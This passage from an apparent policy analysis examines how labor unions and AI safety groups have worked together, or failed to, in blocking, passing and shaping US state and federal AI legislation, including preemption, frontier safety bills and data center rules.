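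The two unions that endorsed the moratorium came closest to supporting a frontier AI rule, since the bill calls for federal approval before release. But they probably endorsed it for other reasons. The professors' association, for instance, emphasized democratic control of technology and good union jobs.

### Stopping bills, passing them and shaping them

Alliances between labor and safety groups have helped most in stopping legislation. Their only clear success is the defeat of preemption in 2025, though unions were just one part of a very large coalition. The defeat fits Leicht's claim about blocking legislation, and he cites it as an example.

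There is much less evidence that alliances with unions help pass safety laws. Leicht recalls in *AI Policy & Labor Politics* that safety advocates sought the support of SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, for California's 2024 frontier safety bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. One veto doesn't prove that unions can't help, since Newsom signed most of labor's own AI bills in 2026 after union leaders tied their political support to them. Unions don't seem to have made a comparable threat over a frontier AI bill.

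Unions have shaped the content of laws, but for their own purposes. E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* reports that Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania wrote proposed data center standards with union leaders. The standards would require developers to pay prevailing wages, submit training plans and create at least 200 construction jobs. A similar bargain on frontier AI might give unions a say in workplace rules in return for lobbying for independent audits. Connecticut's law shows that legislators can combine the two subjects, but it isn't evidence of a deal between the labor and AI safety movements.

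Even the alliance between unions and safety groups against preemption may not last. The 2025 ban threatened state laws on both workers and frontier AI, so both groups had a reason to fight it. The FRONTIER Act would leave most employment laws alone. If Congress takes up a narrow bill of that kind in 2027 and weakens its safety rules, safety groups may want to stop it, but unions will have much less reason to help.
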